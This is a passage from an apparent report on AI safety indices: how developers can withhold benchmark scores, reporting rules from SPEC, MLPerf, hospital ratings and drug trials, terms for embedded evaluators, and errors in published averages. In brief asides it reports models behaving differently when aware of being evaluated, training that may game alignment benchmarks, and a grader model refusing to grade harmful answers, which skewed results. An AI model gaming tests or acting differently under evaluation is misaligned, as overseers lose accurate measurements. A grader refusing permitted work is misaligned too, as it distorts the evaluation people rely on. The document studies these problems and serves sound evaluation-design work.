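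The theory also holds only if readers are suspicious enough, and experiments suggest that many aren't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in pairs. One player had private information and chose whether to reveal it, and the other then had to act on what they knew. The first players tended to reveal good information and withhold bad information, and many of the second players were too trusting when nothing was revealed.

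Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected. Those with the information predicted the receivers' reactions accurately on average, and they withheld more when they expected receivers to be less suspicious. So withholding information is worthwhile partly because some readers are trusting.

Receivers were too trusting when they didn't get repeated feedback showing what silence usually meant. Readers of AI rankings are mostly in the same position, since they seldom learn what a withheld score was. A laboratory game can't show how large the effect is among professional buyers or regulators, although these groups also have no way to learn from results that are never published.

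### Telling omission from an innocent gap

Developers sometimes leave out results that would make them look good. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500. Several leading models already score above 90 on MMLU, so the missing scores are probably excellent results on tests that have become too easy.

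Even this can affect a ranking. The Indian models in the comparison do best on those two tests, which a ranking on the common subset would leave out. This would have the same effect as the deliberate move described earlier, even if nobody intended it.

A builder who wants to know whether an omission was deliberate can look for several kinds of evidence:

- **A record that the result exists.** Internal logs, a confidential report to an evaluator or a statement from an employee can rule out the explanation that nobody ran the test. LeCun's remark is evidence of this kind, though it is only one person's account.
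- **The date of the choice.** A developer that named its tests before running them can't have picked them for their results. *The UCR Time Series Archive* points out that outsiders usually can't tell whether researchers chose a subset before or after seeing the scores.
- **Earlier scores.** If developers tend to drop a test after doing badly on it, low scores should predict later gaps, as they did for health plans. A single case such as OpenAI and BBQ can't show this, but a record of many developers and model versions could.
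- **Whether the excuse fits.** A developer may say that a test has become too easy, and other models' scores can confirm or refute that. It would be a poor excuse for dropping BBQ, on which models' scores still differ widely.
- **What the developer did with other models.** Cost is a believable reason if the company skipped the test for its whole product line. It is less believable if the company ran the test on every model and published only the good scores.

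Outsiders can also run all the tests later and check how the published results rank among them. Suppose a developer published five of ten results, and an independent tester finds that those were the model's five best. If the choice had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of this would be 1 in 252. The chance of publishing the three best of nine would be 1 in 84.

To make this comparison fair, the tester should first put the scores on a common scale, for example by ranking the model against its rivals on each test. Otherwise the "best" results may come from the easiest tests. A match between the published results and the best ones still wouldn't prove that the developer hid anything, because companies tend to do well on the tests they care about and train for. But it would show that the published scores are a poor guide to the missing ones, which is what the builder of the index most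 needs to know.

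## Reporting rules that remove the gain from selective reporting

An index builder often can't find out whether a developer hid a bad result, but it can write rules under which hiding one gains nothing. Worst-case scoring does this, but it also gives the worst score to developers whose results are missing for innocent reasons. Other fields have tried gentler or more precise rules, each of which stops some ways of gaming a ranking but not others.

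### No composite without every component

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is an industry group whose benchmarks computer makers use to advertise the speed of their processors. Its current set, SPEC CPU 2026, has 52 programs in four suites. SPEC calculates a suite's overall score as the geometric mean of a machine's results on all the suite's programs, and every run has to produce correct answers. A company that can't complete even one of the programs therefore has no official overall score for that suite. It can publish an estimate, but it has to print "est." or "estimated" next to the number, not in a footnote.

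If a safety index adopted this rule, xAI would have to report all six CAIS scores for Grok 4.3 to receive a composite score. This would prevent the selective reporting that could have put the model in first place.

SPEC's rules also prevent a trick that Yann LeCun described at Meta, where a different version of a model is used for each benchmark. Each published result must cover one machine and be produced with a single command, so a company can't combine the best parts of several runs. For the compulsory "base" score, the company must compile every program in a suite with the same settings. It can add a "peak" score if it wants to tune each program separately. An AI index could similarly require the same model version, standing instructions and safety filters on every test.

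The rule leaves many models without a composite when gaps are common. Almost any working computer can run SPEC's programs, whereas a safety test may not suit a model or may fail because a filter blocks the questions. Qwen would have no composite because of one missing test, although its other five scores are usable.

Companies can also evade the rule. A developer that expects to come last can skip one test to stay out of the ranking. A computer maker can publish only the suite on which it does well, because SPEC doesn't require the other three. SPEC also lets companies try many compiler settings before the run they publish, so the published run may be the best of dozens.

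SPEC employs no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest. But any SPEC member, often a competitor, can ask for the raw files behind a published result. The company that published the result must supply them within 10 working days, and they then become public. An AI index could adopt this check at little expense, since rivals have the skill and motive to look for mistakes.

### No official composite at all

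MLPerf is a family of speed tests for AI hardware and software, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. It has a separate result for each test and no official overall score. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow anyone to combine the results if they cite the individual scores and explain the method, but nobody may call the combination an official or verified MLPerf score. SPEC has a similar rule for outsiders who combine parts of its benchmarks. In its example, a gaming society may publish a "GamePerfMark" but not call it "SPECgame".

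If an index publishes no average, companies can't inflate it by withholding low scores. But companies still choose which MLPerf tests to enter, so each can advertise the ones it wins. Readers also still want a single number, and if the index maker doesn't publish one, someone who knows less about the missing scores probably will.

MLCommons can enforce its rules because it owns the MLPerf trademark. It gives violators three business days to take down offending material, and it can bar them from future rounds or permanently mark their results as non-compliant. A safety index has less leverage, since a company that dislikes its rank can choose not to mention it. But a trademark would still stop a developer from advertising a partial score under the index's name.

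Both organisations also forbid some kinds of imputation. SPEC allows estimates of speed but not of energy use, because power draw varies too much between chips of the same design. MLCommons doesn't let companies substitute a chip's rated power for a missing measurement. The principle behind both rules is that an estimate has to be accurate enough for its purpose. Estimates of Qwen's missing red-teaming score would fail that test, since six methods gave values from 56 to 91.

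### The worst score only for withheld results

An index maker can keep the incentive of worst-case scoring but penalize only results that a developer has, or could easily get, and won't share. When nobody could obtain the result, the index treats the system neutrally, for example by giving it a rank interval. A missing result with the reason code "withheld" therefore gets the worst score, while one coded "no access" or "failed or blocked" usually doesn't.

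*U.S. News & World Report*, which publishes the best-known American college ranking, has tried penalties of this kind. Reed College in Oregon stopped supplying data in 1995. Colin Diver, then Reed's president, wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2005 that *U.S. News* had given Reed the lowest possible value for each missing figure, and that Reed fell from the second quartile to the bottom quartile in one year. In 2019, statistics students at Reed rebuilt the *U.S. News* formula and estimated that the college should have ranked 38th among liberal arts colleges instead of 90th.

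Reed College refused to take part because it objected to the ranking itself, not because it was hiding bad data. The penalty never persuaded it to return, so for years applicants saw a rank that mostly reflected its refusal.

A milder penalty misleads less, but some developers can still gain by withholding a score. In 2007 Michele Tolley Myers, the president of Sarah Lawrence College, wrote in *The Washington Post* that after her college stopped using SAT scores in admissions, *U.S. News* told her it would assume an average score one standard deviation below that of similar colleges. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of colleges have a real average below that level and would do better by hiding it. The same penalty on MASK, where lower is safer, would give Gemini 49.7 instead of its real 53.8 and Mistral 47.9 instead of 58.6, so both developers would gain by withholding the result.

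#### False excuses

The harder problem is that developers will claim to have an innocent reason. Suppose an index fills unobtainable results with a neutral value n, and gives a developer 100, the worst score, if it exposes the excuse as false. Let x be the real score and q the chance of exposure. Lying gives the developer an expected score of (1 − q)n + 100q, which is no better than the truth if

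q ≥ (x − n) ÷ (100 − n)

Grok's red-teaming score is 90.1, and the other models average 68.6. If 68.6 were the neutral value, the index maker would have to catch at least 68% of false excuses to remove any gain from lying, which few could do.

A larger penalty helps more than better detection. If Grok received the worst possible composite score when selective reporting was exposed, instead of the worst score on one test, a 6% chance of being caught would be enough to remove the gain. The index maker could get much the same effect without printing a false measurement by removing the developer from the edition and publishing the reason.

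A developer can avoid a bad result by never running the test or by blocking testers, for example by closing their accounts. An index should therefore count a score as withheld if the developer refuses to run a required test or to give testers the same access as customers.

### A list fixed before the results are known

Medical researchers have the longest experience with choosing measurements in advance. A drug trial might measure deaths, heart attacks, pain and a dozen other outcomes, and researchers can make a useless drug look good by emphasising whichever outcome improved. This practice, called *outcome switching*, closely resembles choosing benchmarks after seeing the scores.

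In 2004 An-Wen Chan and colleagues compared the original plans of 102 Danish trials with the published articles. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, the main result a trial sets out to measure. Results on whether a treatment worked had more than twice the odds of being fully reported if they were statistically significant than if they were not. When Chan's team asked the researchers about unreported outcomes, 42 of the 49 who answered denied there were any, despite clear evidence to the contrary.

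From July 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless the researchers had registered them publicly before enrolling patients. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin later looked at 55 large trials funded by the US heart institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) registered trials published after 2000. Registration may explain much of the drop, but older and newer trials also differed in other ways, such as how good existing treatments were.

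Other evidence shows that having a register doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues reported in 2009 that only 147 of 323 trials were adequately registered, and that 31% of those 147 published a different primary outcome from the registered one. They could assess the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. Ben Goldacre's COMPare project then checked 67 trials as they appeared in five top journals. It found discrepancies serious enough for a correction letter in 58 trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters.

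So a safety index needs someone whose job is to compare the final results with the registered list of tests. Even then, an AI developer can run a test in an afternoon, dislike the score, and register a list that leaves the test out. Clinical trials mostly avoid this problem because they take years, so researchers who register before the first patient enrolls can't know the result.

The index maker should choose the tests before developers finish the models it will rank. It should also specify which version of each model counts, such as the one that ordinary customers get on release day. Otherwise a developer can test many versions in private and submit the one that happened to score highest, as Meta and Google could on Chatbot Arena.

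A fixed list of tests gets out of date, and a test may turn out to be broken. The index maker can change the list between editions with little risk. If it has to drop a test during an edition, it should decide before looking at who would gain, and drop the test for everyone.

### Tests run by somebody else

If the index maker or an independent group runs every test, as CAIS does, the developer of a released model can't choose which scores appear. The index maker then pays for the testing, and it can test only what it has access to. With public access, it can run a jailbreak test, but it can't find out whether a company's internal monitoring works or how an unreleased model behaves during training.

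In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. The terms matter for an index because a company that can redact or delay an evaluator's findings regains some choice over what to report. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, October 2026) describes reporting that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets.

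Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company can't veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

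A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two have published detailed terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to undermine human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the study's rules on publication.

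| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six staff | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Limited to an agreed scope, for six staff |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
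| Other limits on publication | No veto | No results on models used only inside OpenAI | Staff statements need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| What the evaluator may disclose | That Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it | Refused requests, and whether limits affected its conclusions | How redactions or refused confirmations limit its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms are stronger on access. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that limits on Apollo's access could keep it from reaching a definitive finding. OpenAI's terms for Apollo are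 better in one respect, because they expressly rule out redacting a finding for being unfavourable. Transluce also sends its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Giving evaluators deeper access doesn't guarantee that the public learns more. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw much more, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers go faster.

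Companies have some good reasons to redact evidence. Describing how to defeat a safeguard could help criminals, and describing training methods in detail could help competitors. A score on a standard test rarely helps either group. An index's rules can therefore allow companies to redact the evidence but require them to publish the score, the date of the test and the number of attempts.

The rules should also limit how long developers can delay publication. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That makes sense for a vulnerability that attackers could use. But if the delay runs past the index's deadline, a bad score becomes a missing one. If the developer fixes the problem first, the published score describes a better model than the one customers had been using. The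 index should keep the original score and add the new one.

Some critics think evaluators inside a company can't be a real check on it. Before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The last point is hard to answer while access depends on goodwill, because an evaluator that expects to be invited back has a reason to be polite, whatever its contract allows.

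Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so their verdicts depend heavily on judgement, and outsiders can't develop standards from judgements they can't examine. A redacted expert opinion can still be valuable, but this is a reason to keep such verdicts out of a composite for now rather than average them with measurements such as jailbreak success rates.

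### What the law requires developers to report

Laws can take away the option of staying silent, but the ones in force leave developers free to choose their tests.

| | Who it covers | What developers report | Fixed list of tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | A full report to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed to manage risk | No, only four risk areas |
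| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Public summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk and their results | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of similar models | Similar public documents | No |

The EU code goes furthest on testing. Signatories have to evaluate their models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. They normally have to involve independent evaluators. But they choose the tests, and the detailed results go to the AI Office, not the public. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, though the duties it helps companies meet under the EU's AI Act are binding.

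In California, a large developer has to publish its summary when it releases a new model and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but it has to describe and justify the redactions where it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that published only its best results might conceivably break that ban, but a court would have to decide whether it is misleading to leave out a test the law doesn't require.

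The three make it harder for a developer to publish nothing, and they create records that regulators can inspect. But none of them would force a developer to fill any of the 58 empty cells in Stanford's table of responsible-AI results.

A duty to report results also needs enforcement. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register within a year of finishing, and allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that sponsors had posted results for 64% of the 4,209 trials with results due, and had met the deadline for 41%. The government had not fined anyone by then.

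### How hospital ratings handle missing safety scores

The US government's hospital star ratings are a composite for which reporting is close to compulsory. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) gives hospitals from one to five stars. Deaths, safety of care, readmissions and patient experience each count for 22% of the rating, and timely and effective care counts for 12%. A hospital that doesn't submit its quality data loses a quarter of its annual increase in Medicare payments, so few withhold data to improve their stars.

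Most gaps arise because a small hospital has too few patients for a reliable figure. CMS renormalizes the remaining weights, so if a hospital has no safety score, the other groups' weights rise from 22% to 28.2% and from 12% to 15.4%. CMS requires scores in at least three of the five groups, including deaths or safety, and compares hospitals only with others that have scores in the same number of groups. This approach is reasonable when hospitals don't choose their gaps, but it would work poorly for AI developers because they can withhold results.

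Averaging also lets a hospital with poor safety scores earn a top overall rating if it does well on other measures. In 2026, CMS therefore began capping hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety at four stars, and from 2027 they will lose a star instead. A cap is easier to understand than a geometric mean and avoids the problem that a single zero makes the whole mean zero.

But the cap applies only to hospitals with enough safety measures to have a safety score. A hospital without that score avoids the cap and also benefits from renormalization. Suppose a hospital is 0.5 standard deviations better than average in four groups and 1.5 worse than average in safety. Its weighted score is 0.06 with the safety result and 0.50 without it. This is a minor flaw for hospitals, because they can't easily arrange to have too few infections to be scored. An AI developer could avoid having a score on a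 biology test, so a safety index that uses a cap should also apply it to unexplained missing scores.

### Burdens, secrets and boycotts

Strict rules could favour rich companies. A start-up may not be able to afford dozens of tests, and an all-or-nothing rule would then keep it out of the ranking while larger rivals advertise their places. The index maker can avoid most of this by running the tests itself or paying for them. A legal duty can have a size threshold, as California's does. SPEC's approach would also work. It lets university researchers depart from its rules if they disclose how and mark the result as an estimate. An index shouldn't give small developers a neutral score on tests they skip, because a cheap model can still help someone make a weapon.

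Developers of closed models don't have to open their systems to every tester, because most safety tests need only ordinary customer access, not the weights. If a test needs more access, one independent evaluator can examine the system and publish the score. A model that only selected partners can use, as GPT-5.6 was at first, should not be ranked until outsiders can test it.

A boycott is a more serious threat to a voluntary index. The Future of Life Institute got survey answers from only five of nine companies, and harsher scoring might have reduced that number. But a boycott only works if the index depends on the boycotters for data. In November 2022, Yale's and Harvard's law schools announced that they would stop supplying data to *U.S. News*, and dozens of others followed. The magazine kept ranking them, using figures that law schools must publish to stay accredited, and dropped some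 measures that only the schools could supply. Yale tied for first place in the next edition. For Reed, by contrast, the magazine lacked a full public source and filled the gaps with penalties.

This suggests that a voluntary index should rank companies on results it can get without their help. It can still ask them for more and give credit for disclosure, but a company that refuses should lose only that credit.

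### Training to a known list

If developers know the tests in advance, they can train their models to pass them without making the models safer. SPEC has faced the same problem for decades and bans "benchmark specials", optimisations that speed up its programs but not ordinary software. A company can defend an optimisation by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written, real program by more than 1.75%. In 2024 SPEC invalidated more than 2,600 published results because an Intel compiler had used advance knowledge of one benchmark. The ban was worth having, but many of those results had already been public for a long time.

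The problem may be worse for AI safety. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. Apollo Research showed in earlier work with OpenAI that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. A model could therefore do well on a well-known test and badly in ordinary use.

The index maker can publish the kinds of tests, the weights and the scoring rules, while keeping the actual questions private and replacing them regularly. This is better than keeping the whole list secret, because nobody could check that a secret list had been fixed in advance. To prove that it didn't choose the questions later, the index maker can publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single word. After the edition, it can release the old questions so that anyone can recompute the code.

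The index maker could also write several versions of each test and draw one at random after the developer has released its model. A much higher score on old public questions than on new private ones would suggest that the developer had trained for the listed tests.

### Recommended rules for a voluntary index

A voluntary index can't compel anyone, so its rules should make cooperation unnecessary for the main ranking.

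1. **Fix the tests, weights and model versions before the edition's models come out.** Developers then can't lobby for a convenient list, and the index maker can't adjust it after seeing who wins.
2. **Run every ranked test through ordinary customer access, using accounts the developer can't identify.** This removes the developer's choice of results and makes it hard to give the tester a special version.
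3. **Give a numbered place only to systems with every ranked test.** If a test fails for reasons outside the developer's control, the index should retry it and meanwhile list the system with a rank interval. Qwen would be in this position.
4. **Don't let a developer leave the ranking by refusing.** If it blocks testers that follow its normal terms of use, the missing tests get the worst score, with a label saying so. Without this exception, the third rule would give the weakest developers an easy way out.
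5. **Put evidence that only the company can supply into a separate disclosure score.** Zero is then an accurate result for silence.
6. **Remove a developer from the edition if it gave a false excuse or a special model version.** The index maker will catch few cheats, so the penalty has to be larger than the loss of one score.

The drawback of the fifth rule is that the main ranking will reflect little about internal safeguards, which may matter more than anything a customer can test. But a company can revoke inside access at any time, and a ranking that relied on it would give the most cautious companies a reason to do so.

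### Recommended rules for a mandatory index

A regulator can demand results from inside the company, and it doesn't have to fear a boycott, so it can afford stricter rules.

1. **Name the required tests in regulations, and let a technical body update them on a fixed schedule.** Existing laws leave this choice to developers, which is their main weakness for anyone who wants to compare companies.
2. **Require every result on a covered model, including repeated and abandoned runs.** A rule that asks for one result per test invites developers to run it ten times.
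3. **Give exemptions only before the test, and publish the reason.** A developer that asks afterwards may already know its score. Exempt tests should widen the system's rank interval and never improve its place.
4. **Score any other missing result as the worst, and fine the company as well.** The fine matters because a company may prefer a low rank to publishing an alarming result.
5. **Let the regulator choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the companies.** Evaluators who don't depend on an invitation can be blunt. The developer may ask for redactions of dangerous or commercially sensitive evidence, but the regulator decides, and the score itself always stays public.
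6. **Allow delay only while the developer fixes a flaw that attackers could use, and set a maximum.** Ninety days, a common period for disclosing software vulnerabilities, would be a sensible start.
7. **Cap the overall rating of a system that does very badly on a critical test, and apply the cap to withheld results too.** This closes the gap in the hospital rule.
8. **Repeat a random sample of tests each year.** The clinical trial register shows how little a reporting duty achieves when nobody checks.

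Small developers should be exempt from most of these rules unless their models are capable enough for a critical test to be relevant. In that case, the regulator should pay for the test, since the public has as much interest in the result as it would if a large company had built the model.

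## What to publish beside the ranking, and how to check someone else's

The Future of Life Institute printed Qwen's five-test CAIS average in a row of six-test averages without noting the difference. A few more lines per model would have warned readers. When a publisher leaves them out, readers can often work out how an average was calculated from the component scores.

### What to print for each system

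An index should report coverage as the share of total weight that a system's available scores carry, not as the number of tests. In the earlier invented index with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a system without the attack test has two of its three scores but only half the weight. An index with several levels needs a coverage figure for each, because overall coverage can be much higher than coverage in one part. Meta's coverage is 93% for the whole FLI index but 56% in Current Harms.

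Each missing score needs a reason code, the evidence for that code and the date of the evidence. A code can change after publication, for example from "unknown" to "no access" when the tester answers an email.

The rule for missing scores should be precise enough for a stranger to reproduce the index score. "Equally weighted average of the available tests, no minimum" is precise enough, but "missing data excluded" could also mean that the publisher dropped the test for everyone. Readers who dislike the rule can apply another one to the full score table.

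The table should also give the number of usable answers behind each score, because a test can have gaps of its own that the finished score doesn't show. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses AI models to grade answers on four of its five tests. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a grader on one weak model's HarmBench answers, it graded only 73% of them. It refused to grade most of the rest, and refused more often when the answers were more harmful. Leaving out the ungraded answers would have made the weak model look safer. Kaiyom and colleagues instead chose two other graders, which handled at least 99.8% of the same answers.

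Companies release new model versions every few months, so a company's grade can combine results from several of them. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 sheets, the evidence on xAI covers Grok 4.1 for dangerous capabilities, Grok 4.2 for watermarking and privacy, and Grok 4.3 for the benchmarks. Combining versions is defensible in a ranking of companies, but xAI's grade doesn't describe any single model. In their survey of published safety results, Kaiyom and colleagues used a half-filled circle where only an earlier version of a model had been tested. An index could use the same mark for any score it carries over from an older model.

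An index should report when each test was run. FLI gives May 14, 15 and 31, 2026 for its benchmark tables, but those are the days it retrieved the results. An index that updates continuously should also keep dated copies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a five-test safety index on December 1, keeps the launch results on one page and live results on another. Without the launch page, nobody could later check a claim about who led at launch.

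Finally, a system with a gap needs its rank interval. For Qwen, the whole entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.6-max-preview (Alibaba) |
| Place | Not numbered; third to seventh of eight |
| Average (lower is safer) | 46.9 to 63.6; 56.3 on the five available tests |
| Coverage | 83% of the weight |
| Scores | Virology 99.5; miscalibration 66.3; MASK 38.5; Machiavelli 60.1; TextQuests Harm 17.2 |
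| Gap | Agent Red Teaming; reason unknown |
| Gap rule | No estimate; the missing score could be anything from 0 to 100 |
| Tipping points | Behind Gemini 3.1 Pro unless the missing score is below 64.5; behind DeepSeek V4 Pro if it is above 79.8 |
| Test dates | Not in FLI's table, which gives only the access date of May 15, 2026 |
| Usable answers per test | Not in FLI's table |

A fully tested model needs much less reporting because it has no missing scores, so the extra work is mainly for entries that could mislead readers.

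### What the reporting standards cover

Several groups are trying to standardise how evaluators report their tests. Most of this work concerns completed tests, so it helps less when a score is missing because nobody ran the test.

The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever is a shared file format for results. It supplies some of the data for the coalition's Evaluation Cards, the standard record described earlier. An empty field on a card means that nobody has made a claim, not that the card contains an error. This rule makes sense for a public database that collects results from many places, because it stops readers from treating a missing result as a zero. But an index maker needs more information than that, since a blank that means only "no claim" would be coded "unknown".

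In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US government's standards agency, asked for comments on a draft guide until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary and divides them into three stages: choosing goals and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. An index maker could use the first stage to list the tests it means to run. Readers who have that list can see what is missing from the results.

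The best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has a narrower scope. It excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes "red-team" testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and it includes automated refusal tests in that category. Evaluations of AI agents are excluded too, though the guide says many of its practices apply to them. Qwen's missing test is outside the guide's scope because it is both a red-team test and an agent test.

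*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets out broader principles for developers, governments and independent testers. One aim is to make results comparable, which an index needs. The principles allow for different kinds of evaluators disclosing different amounts. An index maker usually holds no trade secrets about the models it ranks, so it has less excuse than most evaluators for disclosing little.

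Scores can be missing even when a publisher promises to release every result. Gray Swan, an AI security company, makes that promise for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models, but only 54 models have results for help with chemical weapons, and only 20 for cheating on ordinary tasks. Its report on Google's Gemini 4 Neon lists eight results. Publishing every result prevents Gray Swan from hiding bad ones, but anyone who averaged each model's results would still be comparing different sets of tests.

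### Five checks for a reader

A reader can check most published indices in under an hour. The order below puts the quickest checks first.

1. Recompute every average from its components.
2. Count how many components each average covers.
3. Look for zeros and other scores that a working test would be unlikely to produce.
4. Check that the compared scores come from the same test and from the model named in the heading.
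5. Compare the list of components with the previous edition's.

Rounding limits the first check. If a table gives two decimals, each component may be off by up to 0.005, and so may the printed average. With equal weights, a recomputed average can therefore differ from the printed one by up to 0.01 because of rounding alone.

When the publisher doesn't disclose its weights, readers can still do a weaker check, which is whether each composite score lies between its lowest and highest component scores. Any weighted average does, as long as no weight is negative.

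#### Counting the CAIS tests

All eight CAIS averages in FLI's table pass the first check, but Qwen's passes only if the reader divides by five, so the second check reveals the problem immediately.

FLI prints all the averages with two decimals, but six of them end in zero and match the true averages only to one decimal. For example, GPT-5.5's scores average 42.28, but the table has 42.30. Qwen's 56.32 and Mistral's 69.27 are accurate to two decimals, which suggests that somebody calculated those two separately. It therefore isn't clear whether CAIS or FLI decided to average Qwen's five scores, and a reader who wants the reason for the gap would need to ask both.

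### Google's HELM Safety average

FLI's Summer 2026 sheets give averages for eight models on each of four benchmark suites, 32 in all. When recomputed, 28 match to within rounding. The four that don't match are all in the two suites from HELM, Stanford's project for testing language models, and two of the four are for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On HELM Safety, Gemini scores 0.87 on HarmBench, 0.93 on SimpleSafetyTests, 0.94 on AnthropicRedTeam, 0.75 on XSTest and the suspicious zero on BBQ mentioned earlier. These five scores average 0.70, but the printed average is 0.87. Kaiyom and colleagues define the HELM Safety score as the mean of all five tests, and the other seven models' averages follow that definition.

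#### Is the zero real?

Each BBQ question has three possible answers: two groups of people and "I don't know". Stanford AIMS's *BBQ* page, which has 81 models' answers from HELM Safety release 1.17.0, lists 999 questions. At that length, a printed score of 0.00 means at most four correct answers, while random guessing would get about 333. Each question appears once with too little context to settle it and once with enough. To score zero, a model would have to be wrong even when the answer is in the text.

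A failed run is much more likely. HELM marks BBQ by exact match, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, a copy of the software's release notes, lists two related changes: a fix for how another safety test handled empty responses, and better handling of content that Gemini blocks. These entries concern older versions, so they make a failure plausible but don't show that one happened here.

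In the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists BBQ scores for six companies, all 0.93 or higher, which makes the zero look even stranger.

| Company | Model in November 2025 | BBQ | Model in May 2026 | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.99 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 0.97 | GPT-5.5 | 0.96 |
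| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 0.94 | Grok 4.3 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 0.97 | V4 Pro | 0.49 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.93 | Muse Spark | Not available |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | Not evaluated | GLM 5.1 | 1.00 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Not evaluated | Qwen3.6-max-preview | 0.94 |
| Mistral | Not in the index | – | Mistral Large 2512 | 0.14 |

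Like Google's model, Grok and DeepSeek did far worse than their predecessors, and Mistral's 0.14 is well below the level of guessing. Newer models may be answering in a form that exact matching rejects. Too much caution could also explain DeepSeek's 0.49, but not Mistral's score. "I don't know" is the right answer to the half of the questions without enough context, so a model that always gave that answer would score about 0.5.

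If the low BBQ scores share a cause, leaving out only Google's is unfair to the others. Without BBQ, the average would rise by 0.06 for Grok, 0.08 for DeepSeek and 0.13 for Mistral.

#### Where the 0.87 could come from

Gemini's four other scores average 0.8725, so the obvious explanation is that someone left the zero out of the average. At least two other explanations also fit that number.

One is a copying error. Grok's HELM Safety average is also 0.87, and Grok's five scores do support it. Google's and xAI's averages also match on HELM's other suite, AIR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse requests that break laws or company policies. Somebody could have pasted xAI's averages into Google's column in both tables.

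AIR-Bench gives this explanation some support, because Google's average there can't be right if its four component scores are.

| Company | Four component scores | Their mean | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 0.81, 0.83, 0.82, 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| xAI | 0.78, 0.70, 0.80, 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 0.21, 0.42, 0.27, 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Unequal weights could explain the printed average for xAI or for Mistral, but Google's is below its lowest score, which no weighting could produce. In the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), every average equals the simple mean of its four parts, to within rounding.

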